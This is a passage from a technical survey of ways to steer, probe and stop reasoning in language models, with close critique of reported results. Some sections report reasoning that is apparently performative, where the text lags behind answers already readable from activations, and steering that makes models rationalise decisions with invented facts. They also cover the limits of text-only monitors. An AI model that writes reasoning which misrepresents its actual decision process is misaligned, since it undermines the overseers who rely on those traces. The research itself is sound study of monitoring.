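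On AIME 2025, the distilled Qwen-1.5B's accuracy rose from 20.0% to 36.7% and QwQ-32B's from 63.3% to 73.3%. As a control, Zhang and colleagues inserted the prompt at every switch, up to the same limit of three, without consulting the reward model. Qwen-1.5B then scored 18.9%, slightly below the unmodified model. Encouragement alone therefore doesn't explain the gain, and its timing seems to matter.

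But the results depend on the threshold to an implausible degree. This is accuracy on AIME 2024:

| Threshold | Distilled Qwen-1.5B | Distilled Qwen-7B | Distilled Qwen-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 28.9% | 55.5% | 72.6% | 79.5% |
| 0.68 | 30.0% | 53.3% | 63.3% | 73.3% |
| 0.69 | 30.0% | 43.3% | 63.3% | 73.3% |
| 0.70 | 40.0% | 66.7% | 76.7% | 86.7% |
| 0.71 | 30.0% | 43.3% | 63.3% | 73.3% |

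A change of 0.01 in the threshold should affect only the few thoughts that score between the two values, so it is hard to see why it would lower QwQ-32B's score by 13 points, or why the same threshold would be best for every model. Every score with an intervention also equals a whole number of problems out of 30. Zhang and colleagues describe their accuracies as averages over 32 responses, but such averages would rarely all be whole numbers of problems, so these look like single runs. If the threshold of 0.70 was partly a lucky choice, the headline gains are too large. The results also depend on the reward model. With three others, Qwen-1.5B scored only 21.1 to 24.8% on AIME 2025.

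### Steering by confidence

SmartSwitch needs a second model running alongside the first. Li, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning with Balanced Thinking*, instead used the model's own confidence to set the sign and strength of a steering vector. Their method is called ReBalance. It measures confidence in a step as the geometric mean of the highest next-token probability at each position:

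c = exp( (1/n) Σ ln p_max )

For a step of two tokens whose highest probabilities are 0.9 and 0.4, c is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. ReBalance also tracks how much c varies over the last two steps.

Li and colleagues treat low, unstable confidence as overthinking and high, stable confidence as underthinking, by which they mean settling too early on a wrong path. Wang and colleagues use "underthinking" for jumping between ideas, which Li and colleagues count as overthinking because it makes confidence unstable. Both methods push a model to stay with one approach when it keeps switching, but only Li and colleagues' method, ReBalance, also pushes a model to explore when it is very confident.

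The researchers built the vector from traces on 500 MATH problems. They averaged the activations at the first token of each overthinking step, subtracted the average for underthinking steps, and scaled the difference v to length 1. While the model writes, they change the activation at the first token of each step:

h′ = h + αv, where α = sign(c − τ) · B · tanh|c − τ|

Here τ is the threshold for high confidence, and tanh rises smoothly and levels off at 1. The multiplier B depends on the model and on whether its recent steps look like overthinking, underthinking or neither. With τ = 0.9 and B = 1, a confidence of 0.6 gives α ≈ −0.29, which pushes the model toward commitment, and a confidence of 0.95 gives α ≈ +0.05, which pushes it weakly toward exploration. Confidence can't exceed 1, so for the same B the push toward exploration stays small.

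Correcting underthinking still seems to matter on hard problems. When Li and colleagues set the underthinking value of B to zero, the distilled Qwen-1.5B's accuracy fell from 43.9% to 39.4% on OlympiadBench, a set of hard competition problems, but only from 83.0% to 82.0% on MATH-500. In their tests, a constant push toward exploration raised accuracy but made traces longer (by 147% for QwQ-32B at α = 3), while a constant push toward commitment saved tokens but lowered accuracy. Varying the push did better than either, with higher accuracy and shorter traces.

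### Tracking difficulty

*DyCon* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping group, uses an estimate of the remaining reasoning length as the trigger. It fits a linear formula that predicts the number of tokens left in the reasoning from the activation at each paragraph break, using traces on 600 MATH problems. The paper puts this remaining length on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1 and calls it difficulty, d. The formula accounted for roughly 80% of the variation in d.

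DyCon reads activations but doesn't change them. Like the switching penalty, it lowers logits, in this case those of reflection words such as "Wait". If m is how far a word's logit lies above the average logit, DyCon subtracts

δ = (1 − d) · m when d is below a threshold, and δ = (1 − d) · √m when d is at or above it

For a word with m = 9, an easy stretch with d = 0.2 gives δ = 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, which cuts the word's odds by a factor of more than 1,000. A hard stretch with d = 0.8 gives δ = 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which cuts the odds by a little under half. The main method therefore suppresses reflection less on hard stretches but never increases it. Tu and colleagues treat a version that can do both as a variant.

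Replacing the changing estimate with a constant lowered the distilled Qwen-7B's accuracy from 92.0% to 88.4% on MATH-500 and from 53.3% to 33.3% on AIME 2024. The constant also shortened the output much more, so stronger overall suppression may explain some of the loss. A fairer control would suppress reflection by the same average amount but at the wrong moments.

### Pulling activations back into an efficient region

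*Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* defines a region where the activations should be. Ideally, this region would contain the steps that make progress, meaning they don't lower the chance of a right answer and save at least as many later tokens as they use. Measuring this takes many sampled continuations before and after every step. As a substitute that needs less computation, the researchers gave the model 300 MATH problems with their answers and asked for concise solutions. They compared the activations at paragraph breaks in these solutions with those in ordinary traces.

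The researchers first used PCA to reduce each activation to between 10 and 16 numbers. The concise steps clustered together, with ordinary steps scattered around them. They then sorted the ordinary steps into eight groups and drew a flat boundary between each group and the concise steps. Together, the boundaries enclose the region where the concise steps cluster.

During generation, the method checks the activation at each paragraph break. If its reduced form z lies inside the region, nothing changes. If it lies outside, the method finds the nearest point z* in the region and adds the difference back to the full activation x:

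x′ = x + Uᵀ(z* − z)

The matrix U reduces the activation, and its transpose Uᵀ converts the correction back to full size. For example, if the only boundary requires the first number to be at most 2, then z = (5, 1) moves to (2, 1), while (1, 1) does not move. The direction and size of the push depend on the current activation, so there is no strength to tune for each problem. But the method does not specifically push toward exploration, and it does not correct a premature switch if the activation stays inside the region.

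All three groups tested the distilled Qwen-7B model:

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReBalance | 89.8% → 92.6%, −22% tokens | 30.0% → 40.0%, −7% | 33.8% → 39.4%, −30% |
| DyCon | 92.0% → 92.0%, −19% | 36.7% → 36.7%, −19% | 38.4% → 47.0%, −29% |
| Efficient region | 91.6% → 92.2%, −29% | 26.9% → 39.0%, −19% | 48.9% → 51.0%, −36% |

The unmodified model's score on GPQA Diamond ranges from 33.8% to 48.9%, a difference larger than any of the gains. The two groups with low starting scores also report the largest gains on this benchmark. Some of those gains may come from more traces finishing in time or stating their answer in the expected format.

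*Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* also reports a rerun of ReBalance with its default settings. On MATH-500, ReBalance cut Qwen-7B's tokens by 7%, about a third of the saving originally reported, and raised accuracy by 0.5 points. On GPQA Diamond, it helped Qwen-7B but lowered Qwen-1.5B's accuracy from 33.3% to 22.7% and made the traces 10% longer, even though the method adapts within each trace.

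### Telling a premature switch from a justified one

A switch is premature if the model is more likely to reach the right answer by staying with its current idea than by switching. An idea with a 30% chance of success is worth keeping if the alternative has a 10% chance, but not if it has a 50% chance. Without the correct answer, an intervention can only estimate these probabilities, and each method relies on a signal that may not track either one closely.

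| Method | Signal | What the signal misses |
|---|---|---|
| Switching penalty | Tokens since the thought began | Whether the thought is any good |
| SmartSwitch | Reward model's score for the abandoned thought | Whether the new idea is better; switches with no cue word |
| ReBalance | Confidence and how much it varies | Confident mistakes; useful hesitation |
| DyCon | Predicted remaining length | Whether the remaining work is useful |
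| Efficient region | Distance from concise solutions | Exploration that a model needs when it doesn't know the answer |

DyCon's limitation could matter in practice. A model stuck in a rechecking loop will continue for a long time, so if the estimate is accurate, DyCon will treat the loop as a hard problem and suppress "Wait" only weakly. The efficient region has a different weakness. The model already had the answer when it wrote the concise solutions, so they contain few of the false starts it would need to find an answer from scratch. However, the researchers checked for lost exploration by counting how often at least one of several attempts solved an AMC or AIME problem, and that rate stayed the same or improved.

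Other work tries to produce the signal with less compute or base it on more information. *SAT* (2026) uses confidence patterns to train a 30-million-parameter judge of individual steps, which has about 99% fewer parameters than a standard process reward model. A judge that relies on confidence may still miss incorrect steps that have high confidence.

In *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) steer the model at paragraph starts where it is unusually uncertain about its next word. To find the steering directions, they had the model write 32 possible next steps at such points in practice problems, and a language model judged which ones made progress. The steering vectors point from the steps that made no progress toward those that did. With Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, average accuracy rose from 63.3% to 70.0%,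 and the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts rose from 70.0% to 83.3%. Judging possible next steps comes closer to comparing staying with an idea against switching, but it happens only while building the vectors. During use, the method doesn't intervene when the model drops a good idea without being uncertain about its next word.

A probe trained to predict correctness from activations could estimate more directly whether the current idea will work. Deciding whether to switch would still require some estimate for the alternative.

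### Training the model to stay with good ideas

Correct answers are available during training, so researchers can test an abandoned idea by making the model finish it. Peng and colleagues did this in SteadyThought, where they located switches by phrases such as "another way" and by jumps in uncertainty on both sides of a paragraph break. The jumps reveal switches that have no cue phrase, as when a model gives up on angles and writes "Let me think about the coordinates".

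One method trains a model to continue promising thoughts instead of switching away from them. For each thought before a switch, the model receives only the question and that thought, and continues with the probability of words such as "wait" and "but" reduced to almost zero. The thought counts as promising if this continuation reaches the right answer. The model is then trained to prefer this continuation over the one it originally wrote, using an objective that corrects for their difference in length.

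For Qwen3-8B, average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 80.2% to 84.2%, and token use fell by 34.5%. In the same comparison, SEAL raised accuracy by 2.4 points and cut token use by 9.2%. The training probably reduces overthinking as well as underthinking, because the model can learn to avoid the original continuation even when it isn't wrong. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B's traces shrank from 1,759 to 637 tokens while accuracy stayed at about 96%.

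A model trained this way might also keep pursuing bad ideas. To check, Peng and colleagues collected first thoughts that another model had judged wrong and had each model continue from them. The distilled Qwen-1.5B reached the right answer in 13.2% of cases before training and 20.3% after. Qwen3-8B went from 23.5% to 26.6%.

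## Probes that read correctness and progress from hidden states

The methods in the previous section used indirect signals, such as confidence or predicted length, to judge an idea. Researchers can instead train a probe to read correctness from the model's activations (usually called hidden states in this literature). If the probe is accurate, software can use it to decide when to stop the reasoning. The probe's weights also define a direction, and researchers have tried steering along it.

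### Training and scoring a probe

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in an activation h by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

For a correctness probe, each training example is an activation with a label, 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only w and b until p is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. For example, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1, the activation (3, 4) gives p = σ(1) = 0.73 and (1, 4) gives p = σ(−3) = 0.05.

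The test examples must come from different questions than the training examples, or the probe may just recognize questions from training. Kirin (2026) reports in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* that a mistake of this kind inflated the results of an earlier paper on the same model.

Researchers usually report ROC-AUC (also written AUROC), which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer scores higher in five of the six pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so the AUC is 0.83.

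AUC depends only on the order of the scores. To stop the reasoning at "90% sure", one also needs answers with a score of 0.9 to be right about 90% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures this. It sorts the answers into bins by score and averages the gap between score and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − average score_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total. If 60 answers score about 0.9 and 80% of them are right, while 40 answers score about 0.3 and 30% of them are right, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

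A probe can have a low ECE without distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. If 77% of a model's answers are right, a probe that always outputs 0.77 has an ECE of zero, but its AUC is 0.5.

### Reading whether an intermediate answer is right

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained correctness probes on five of DeepSeek's distilled models and QwQ-32B. They split each trace into chunks at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", then merged chunks until each contained an intermediate answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted these answers and compared them with the true ones. The probe read the last layer's activation at the last token of each chunk. A linear probe often did about as well as one with an extra layer.

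They report AUCs above 0.7 when the training and test problems came from the same dataset, and over 0.9 for the distilled Qwen-32B on AIME, though that test covered only 25 problems. The ECE was mostly 0.10 or less, but reached 0.13 or 0.14 in three of 24 cases. The next table gives the AUC, then the ECE, for the distilled Llama-8B's probes when they were trained on one dataset and tested on another. KnowLogic is a set of multiple-choice logic questions.

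| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.08 | 0.69, 0.25 | 0.56, 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83, 0.04 | 0.84, 0.03 | 0.76, 0.28 | 0.63, 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77, 0.17 | 0.74, 0.19 | 0.81, 0.31 | 0.67, 0.07 |

The probes transfer well between GSM8K and MATH. The logic probe still ranks math answers fairly well, but its scores no longer match the real success rates, so a stopping threshold chosen on logic questions would be unreliable on math. Even the math probes are badly calibrated on AIME. A probe trained on easier problems may be overconfident on harder ones, where stopping too soon does the most harm. The 0.67 for logic questions is also below the 0.7 minimum that Zhang and colleagues give.

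The probe could predict whether the next answer would be correct before the model wrote it. Its accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a chunk and about 74% near the end, compared with a peak of 79%. These accuracies are hard to interpret because about 77% of this model's MATH chunks contained a right answer, so always guessing "right" would be nearly as accurate as the probe at its best. The AUC, which doesn't reward such guessing, also rose toward the end of the chunk.

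Zhang and colleagues tested early exit on Llama-8B's finished MATH traces by stopping at the first answer whose probe score exceeded a threshold. A threshold of 0.85 saved about 24% of tokens with 88.2% accuracy, and a threshold of 0.9 saved 19% with 88.6% accuracy, the same as without stopping early. Taking the answer after a fixed number of chunks gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe with a similar number of tokens. The savings could differ in live use, because merging chunks around an answer sometimes requires text that the model hasn't written yet.

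They also trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant model, and that probe did much worse. They suggest that training on long traces strengthens the encoding of correctness. But the assistant model wrote one short solution per problem, while the distilled model had often checked its answer several times by the end of the trace. Those checks are in the text, so a probe can pick up their results even if the distilled model doesn't encode correctness more strongly. The models also got different problems wrong. To separate these explanations, one could run both models over the same written traces and train a probe on each.

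Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, raise two further concerns. MATH was public before these models were trained, so a probe may partly detect memorized answers. The early-exit test also allowed only 10,000 tokens per problem, and when they ran the distilled Qwen-7B on AIME 2025, 56.7% of traces exceeded that limit. The token limit matters less for the published savings, which come from the easier MATH problems.

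### Difficulty and wording as rival explanations

A probe can also score well by detecting hard questions, since models get those wrong more often. Difficulty could even explain why Zhang and colleagues' probe beat stopping after a fixed number of chunks. A probe that only detected easy problems would stop the reasoning early on those and let it continue on hard ones.

Kirin tested a probe on Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. The probe read the first 48 tokens of reasoning on logic puzzles, using only attempts that had not yet stated an answer. It reached an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model gave its own tokens. On a second, harder set of puzzles, the probe scored 0.683, about the same as the 0.681 from combining token probabilities with simple facts about the question, such as the number of steps in the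 proof. Combining all of these with the probe gave 0.734, but the gain was uncertain enough that it could be zero.

When Kirin compared two attempts at the same question, the probe scored the right attempt above the wrong one in 74% of 73 pairs, so it detected something besides the question's difficulty. But a simple classifier given only the words of the question and the same 48 tokens was right in 75%. The probe was right in 76% of pairs where the wrong attempt went on to state its answer sooner than the right one, and in 52% of the others, so it may have detected that the model was rushing. On GSM8K, the probe was right in 53% of pairs, which is consistent with chance.

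A probe can be accurate without detecting the property it is meant to detect. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes told deductive, inductive and abductive tasks apart with 100% accuracy, but differences in task format explained all of that accuracy. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that correctness probes reflect how the model spreads probability over the answers in the probe's training data, rather than a general concept of correctness. Its main experiments use Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 models, so the argument still needs testing on long reasoning traces.

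### Answers that are readable before the text states them

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer, whether or not it was right. They studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B on four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests factual recall, and GPQA Diamond, which requires several steps of reasoning.

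They compared three ways to find the answer partway through a trace:

- An attention probe reads the activations of all the tokens so far. It learns which tokens to give more weight, then predicts the answer from their weighted combination.
- Forced answering cuts the trace off and makes the model choose an option at once.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads only the text and names the answer the model has settled on, or replies that the text doesn't show one yet.

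Boppana and colleagues found that linear probes on a single token did little better than chance. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' results, because their probe read the token right after an answer, while Boppana and colleagues needed a probe that worked anywhere in the trace.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the start of the trace, long before the monitor could. On GPQA, all three methods began near chance and improved together. To quantify the gap, the researchers measured how fast each method's accuracy rose at each point in the trace, then averaged the absolute difference between its rate and the monitor's. A value near zero means the answer became predictable from the text about as fast as it did with the other method.

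| Model | Questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident in its answer but keeps writing as if it were still deciding. In one example, R1 answers a multiple-choice question about what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe's confidence in one option is above 90% from the first step, yet R1 writes that it needs to recall the term and goes through all four options three times.

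The gap between the probe and the monitor doesn't show that the model settles every easy question at the start. On an easy question, the model's first guess usually turns out to be its final answer, so a probe can predict that answer even if the model might still have changed it. The monitor was also told to wait until the text showed an answer, which lowers its early accuracy. A stricter test is whether the probe's confidence starts at 90% or more and never falls below that, which happened in 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU (41%).

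Model size also affected how predictable the answer was at the start. On MMLU, the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model's answer was barely predictable, while the full R1's was highly predictable, probably because a larger model recalls more answers directly instead of working them out.

#### Belief shifts and backtracking

Boppana and colleagues had the monitor mark backtracks, sudden realizations and reconsiderations. Together, these made up 2.0% of steps in the 215 consistently confident traces and 4.5% in the others. Backtracks alone made up 0.1% and 0.3%. This suggests that backtracking isn't just for show, since if it were, it should be equally common whether or not the model was already sure.

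According to the abstract, these behaviors occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large belief shifts, but a factor of about two doesn't support a claim that strong. The timing was also inconsistent. In R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after a jump in the probe's prediction as at other times. This pattern disappeared on GPQA, and in GPT-OSS the jump tended to come after the reconsideration. The results also changed with the window size. Uncertain traces contain more backtracking, but these data don't establish that a change in belief triggers it.

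On one Python question, a backtrack did matter. The probe predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. At step 38, the trace included the observation that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

#### Stopping when the probe is confident

Boppana and colleagues report that stopping early saves up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA with similar accuracy. On MMLU, stopping R1 at 95% confidence saved 68% of tokens and kept 97% of its original accuracy. On GPQA, stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% of tokens and also kept 97%. If the original accuracy were 80%, keeping 97% of it would mean losing 2.4 points, so the larger saving on GPQA does reduce accuracy. In the Python example, a 90% threshold would probably have ended the trace before the correction.

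Here the probe itself supplies the answer by choosing one of four letters. For a math problem with an open answer, the probe could signal when to stop, but the model would still have to produce the answer.

### Decisions that are readable before reasoning starts

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tried to predict a model's decision before it had written any reasoning. Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B received requests and a list of software tools, and had to decide whether to call a tool. On two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, a linear probe on the activation just before the first reasoning token predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 for both models. Prediction got worse about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then became almost perfect by the end. The early prediction matched the final one over 80% of the time.

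The prompt alone may explain much of this. If someone asks for the weather and the only tool sets the volume, a reader can guess the decision without seeing any activations. Comparing the probe with a classifier that reads only the prompt would show how much the activations add.

The researchers also built a steering vector from the activations before reasoning, using the difference of means between requests that led to a tool call and requests that didn't. At the highest strength they used, it changed these shares of 100 decisions in each setting:

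| Model | Benchmark | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task, taken from activations of similar size, changed no decisions, so the effect depends on the vector's direction. When steering did change a decision, the model's reasoning often justified the new one. For example, when asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, the unsteered Qwen model explains that it can't. The steered model's reasoning mentions the same problem but concludes that setting the volume to 100 is the right action. Two model judges gave the same classification to 58 of the tool calls that steering induced in Qwen on When2Call. In 53 of those, the reasoning included invented facts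 or intentions that weren't in the request.

Esakkiraja and colleagues take the flips as evidence that an early decision shapes the reasoning. But their method can't separate an early effect from a late one, because they added the vector throughout the prompt and the response, including when the model made its final choice. Adding it only before the first reasoning token would test their claim directly.

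### Reading and shifting progress

Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, looked in a model's hidden states for information about how far through its reasoning it is. They labeled token j of an N-token trace with j/N, then fitted a vector θ so that θ·h approximates this label, where h is the last layer's activation at that token. They used the distilled Qwen-32B and Llama-8B, with five responses to each of 30 problems from MATH-500 or GSM8K.

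The linear fit worked on new problems, and a small neural network did no better. A network that also used information from earlier tokens gave smoother and more accurate predictions, which the researchers displayed as a progress bar. Predicted progress often dropped when the model started to verify its answer by another method. This could reflect an internal estimate of the remaining work, or it could come from the wording, because a trace uses different language near its end than near its start. The prediction also shifted in characteristic ways at certain words, which fits the second explanation.

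To speed up the reasoning, they replaced h with h + αθ. The predicted progress becomes

θ·(h + αθ) = θ·h + α‖θ‖²

If ‖θ‖² were 0.002, α = 100 would raise the probe's output by 0.2. On a problem about seating eight people around a table, the unsteered Qwen-32B was still rechecking its work after 2,048 tokens. With α = 100, it reached the right answer, 720, in 806 tokens. The next table shows how many MATH-500 problems Qwen-32B answered correctly under three token limits.

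| Token limit | Unsteered | Steered, α = 100 | Prompt asking for concise reasoning | Prompt and steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 36 | 100 | 53 | 148 |
| 1,024 | 154 | 201 | 211 | 256 |
| 2,048 | 278 | 284 | 316 | 300 |

Nearly all the benefit from steering alone disappears with a 2,048-token limit, so most of it came from finishing before the cutoff. At that limit, steering reduced Llama-8B's correct answers from 112 to 102. In one setting with the concise prompt, steering shortened Llama-8B's average response on GSM8K by about 30%.

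Eisenstadt and colleagues conclude that the progress vector acts as a control signal in the model's own computation. Their intervention is too late in the network to show that. They add the vector after all the attention layers, just before the model converts the activation into logits. If W is the matrix for that conversion, and ignoring any normalization in between, the new logits are

W(h + αθ) = Wh + αWθ

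The second term is the same at every token, so steering raises or lowers each word's logit by a fixed amount throughout the trace. Wang and colleagues' penalty on switching words works similarly, but steering affects the whole vocabulary. The result shows that making some words more likely shortens the reasoning, but this could happen even if the model doesn't use θ to track its progress.

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *SpecExit*, use progress only as a signal to stop. Many systems already run a small draft model that proposes the next few tokens for the large model to check. Yang and colleagues trained the draft model to also predict confidence, progress and remaining length. For the training labels, they cut off each trace after successive paragraphs and found the earliest point at which the model still gave its original answer. Reasoning therefore counts as finished once there is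 enough of it to answer, which is a more useful definition than the point where the model happened to stop.

The distilled Llama-8B's responses on GSM8K shrank from 1,008 to 333 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 76.4% to 75.3%. Qwen3-4B-Thinking used 54% fewer tokens on GSM8K, 29% fewer on MATH-500 and 9% fewer on AIME, so again less could be cut on hard problems.

### Finding where a trace went wrong

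A wrong answer can mean that the problem is too hard for the model, or that the model made one bad move on a problem it could solve. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, separated these cases by resampling. They cut incorrect traces from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B at many points, had the model continue several times from each one, and recorded how often it reached the right answer. They then sorted the traces into three types:

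- In a capability gap, the success rate is never above 10%, even from the start.
- In a near miss, the model can still recover up to the end, but this attempt came out wrong.
- In a derailed trace (a "PIT" in the paper), the model could have recovered until some step, after which the success rate stays at 10% or less.

For example, suppose the success rates after each of five steps are 0.5, 0.05, 0.4, 0.05 and 0. The rate drops at the second step but recovers at the third, so the fourth step derails the trace.

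A correctness probe reached an AUC of 0.81 for both the 4B and 8B models. A classifier that used 11 features of the text, such as how often the model verified or backtracked, scored 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. The researchers had decided in advance that they required a gain of at least 0.05 as evidence that the probe used information in the hidden states, and the gain was smaller than that for both models.

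The probe also missed many failures. At the end of incorrect 8B traces, it rated 81% of derailed traces and 47% of near misses as at least 50% likely to be correct. It missed about as many capability gaps as derailed traces. Controlling for length, difficulty, answer position and the initial chance of success reduced the difference between derailed traces and near misses to 12.5 points in the 8B model and 3.7 in the 4B model. A higher threshold would catch more of these errors but also reject more correct answers.

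A second probe, trained on the success rates from resampling, reversed this order. In the 8B model, the first probe scored a derailed trace above a near miss 76% of the time, compared with 40% for the second, even though both read the same layers. A probe's score therefore depends on how it was trained as well as on what the model computes. The two probes differed in several ways besides their labels, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

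Finding the derailing step was harder still. The step usually comes late, at a median of 70% of the way through a 4B trace and 75% through an 8B one, so one baseline is to guess a fixed fraction of the trace's length. A probe trained to find the step in 4B traces never beat this baseline in ten runs, though averaging five probes did under one of two training schemes. Subhnil and colleagues think the main problem is noisy labels, because each success rate comes from only 4 to 16 continuations. The hidden states may still contain the step's location, even though these probes couldn't recover it.

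### Why a good readout can be a poor lever

If one direction in a model's activations separates right reasoning from wrong reasoning, adding it to the activations might make the model right more often. Nwadike and colleagues tested this on a 3-million-parameter model, small enough to search thoroughly, that they trained from scratch on an arithmetic game. Given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, for example, the model might try 6 × 75 = 450, go back, and then find 10 × 50 = 500 and 500 − 75 = 425. A program can label every step by checking whether the target is still reachable from that state.

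By the end of a trace, linear probes predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUC of about 0.94. The researchers then steered with probe weights, differences of means, and vectors optimized to make right answers more likely. They varied the layer, the part of the model, the token position and the strength. On 256 test problems, one of the best mean-difference settings corrected five wrong answers but made four right ones wrong. An optimized vector corrected five and made three wrong, while steering with probe weights in all 22 attention heads corrected three and made seven wrong. More frequent steering changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

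With so few changes, the test could have missed a small benefit, and a tiny model trained on one game may not behave like a large reasoning model. But other experiments had similar results. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) steered seven models along the direction of a probe for false answers, at six strengths each, and corrected none of those answers. The models were small or old, and the paper notes that its steering may have been badly tuned. Kirin also failed to improve Ouro's answers by steering along probe directions, and compares the signal to a fuel gauge, since moving the needle doesn't fill the tank. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) steered the distilled Qwen-7B along a direction that predicts problem difficulty. The effect was no different from that of random directions, and the model's reasoning stayed within 5% of its normal length.

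Part of the explanation is how training sets a probe's weights. Suppose the activation is (1 + n, n) when the reasoning is right and (n, n) when it is wrong, where n varies randomly from trace to trace. If n varies a lot, the first number alone is a poor guide to correctness, but subtracting the second gives exactly 1 for right reasoning and 0 for wrong. A good probe therefore learns w = (1, −1). The difference of means is (1, 0), so steering along it changes only the first number. Steering along w also changes the second, which is unrelated to correctness but which later layers may use for something else.

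That can't be the whole reason, because the other two kinds of vector also failed in the arithmetic game. The direction may only record a result of the computation. If one part of the model does the arithmetic and another detects that the numbers fit, editing the second part won't correct the arithmetic. Where the edit is made also matters. Zhang and colleagues' probes read the last layer, where nearly all the computation for that token is already done.

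A fixed vector also makes the same change to the hidden states in every problem, but each error needs its own correction. A correctness vector can't specify that one product should be 450 and another 500. A fixed vector may be enough for an action that is the same in every problem, such as stopping, checking again or calling a tool. This would explain why vectors for reflection or tool use change behavior much more reliably than vectors for correctness. Steering these actions can still raise accuracy, but only when the model can find the right answer once it checks or stops at the right time.

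### Using an intervention as a test

Qi and Jiang (2026), in *Prune to Probe*, briefly disturb the model's activations and use the effect on its output to decide whether to stop. In the last eight layers of Qwen3-8B, they find 256 internal values that help keep the model writing after it has given an answer, excluding any that also help it complete the answer. Once the model states an answer, they set these values to zero for one step and measure the stop margin, which is the logit of the marker that ends the reasoning minus the highest logit among all other tokens. They repeat this with two random sets of 256 values.

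If h_B is the normal stop margin, h_T the margin with the chosen values removed, and h₁ and h₂ the margins for the random sets, they compute

c = h_T − max(h₁, h₂)

d = max(|h₁ − h_B|, |h₂ − h_B|)

On math problems, the software ends the reasoning if c is at least 6 and d is at most 0.75. A large c means that removing the targeted values makes the model much more likely to stop, and a small d means that random damage has little effect. For example, if the normal margin is −8, the targeted one is −1 and the random ones are −7.8 and −8.3, then c = 6.8 and d = 0.3, so the software ends the reasoning. It also does so without this test if ending the reasoning is already the most likely next step. If neither condition is met, the software discards the altered activations and the model continues normally.

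Using the changes only temporarily matters because permanent changes did not reliably save tokens. The same values can support useful work later in the trace.

In 512 attempts at MATH problems, the test led to 86 early stops, all at correct answers. The full method kept all 428 answers that were correct without it and fixed six that were wrong, but saved only 2.6% of tokens. A stricter version saved 1.1% with Qwen3-1.7B on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU.

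The strength of the reaction did not predict whether the answer was right (AUC 0.502). Qi and Jiang interpret it as a measure of how settled the model's answer is. Of the 190 early stops on MMLU-Pro, 71 were at wrong answers, most of which the model would have kept if it had continued reasoning.

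## Experiments on confidence, hedging and abstention

"Confidence" can refer to how likely an answer is to be right, how certain the model is according to its activations, or how certain the wording sounds. Suppose a model writes "I think it's probably 42" on a type of problem it gets right 90% of the time. The wording sounds unsure, but the answer has a 90% chance of being right, and the model's activations may resemble those for answers it rates as near certain. Steering could change any one of these without the others. Making a model surer saves tokens if its current answer is right, but can prevent it from correcting a wrong one.

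The probes in the previous section were meant to estimate the model's chance of being right. Cheng and colleagues instead studied how sure the model is of a proposed answer, and whether that determines if it stops at that answer.

### Asking for confidence at each answer proposal

After each proposal, Cheng and colleagues added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and read the probability of each digit. The stated confidence is the expected value:

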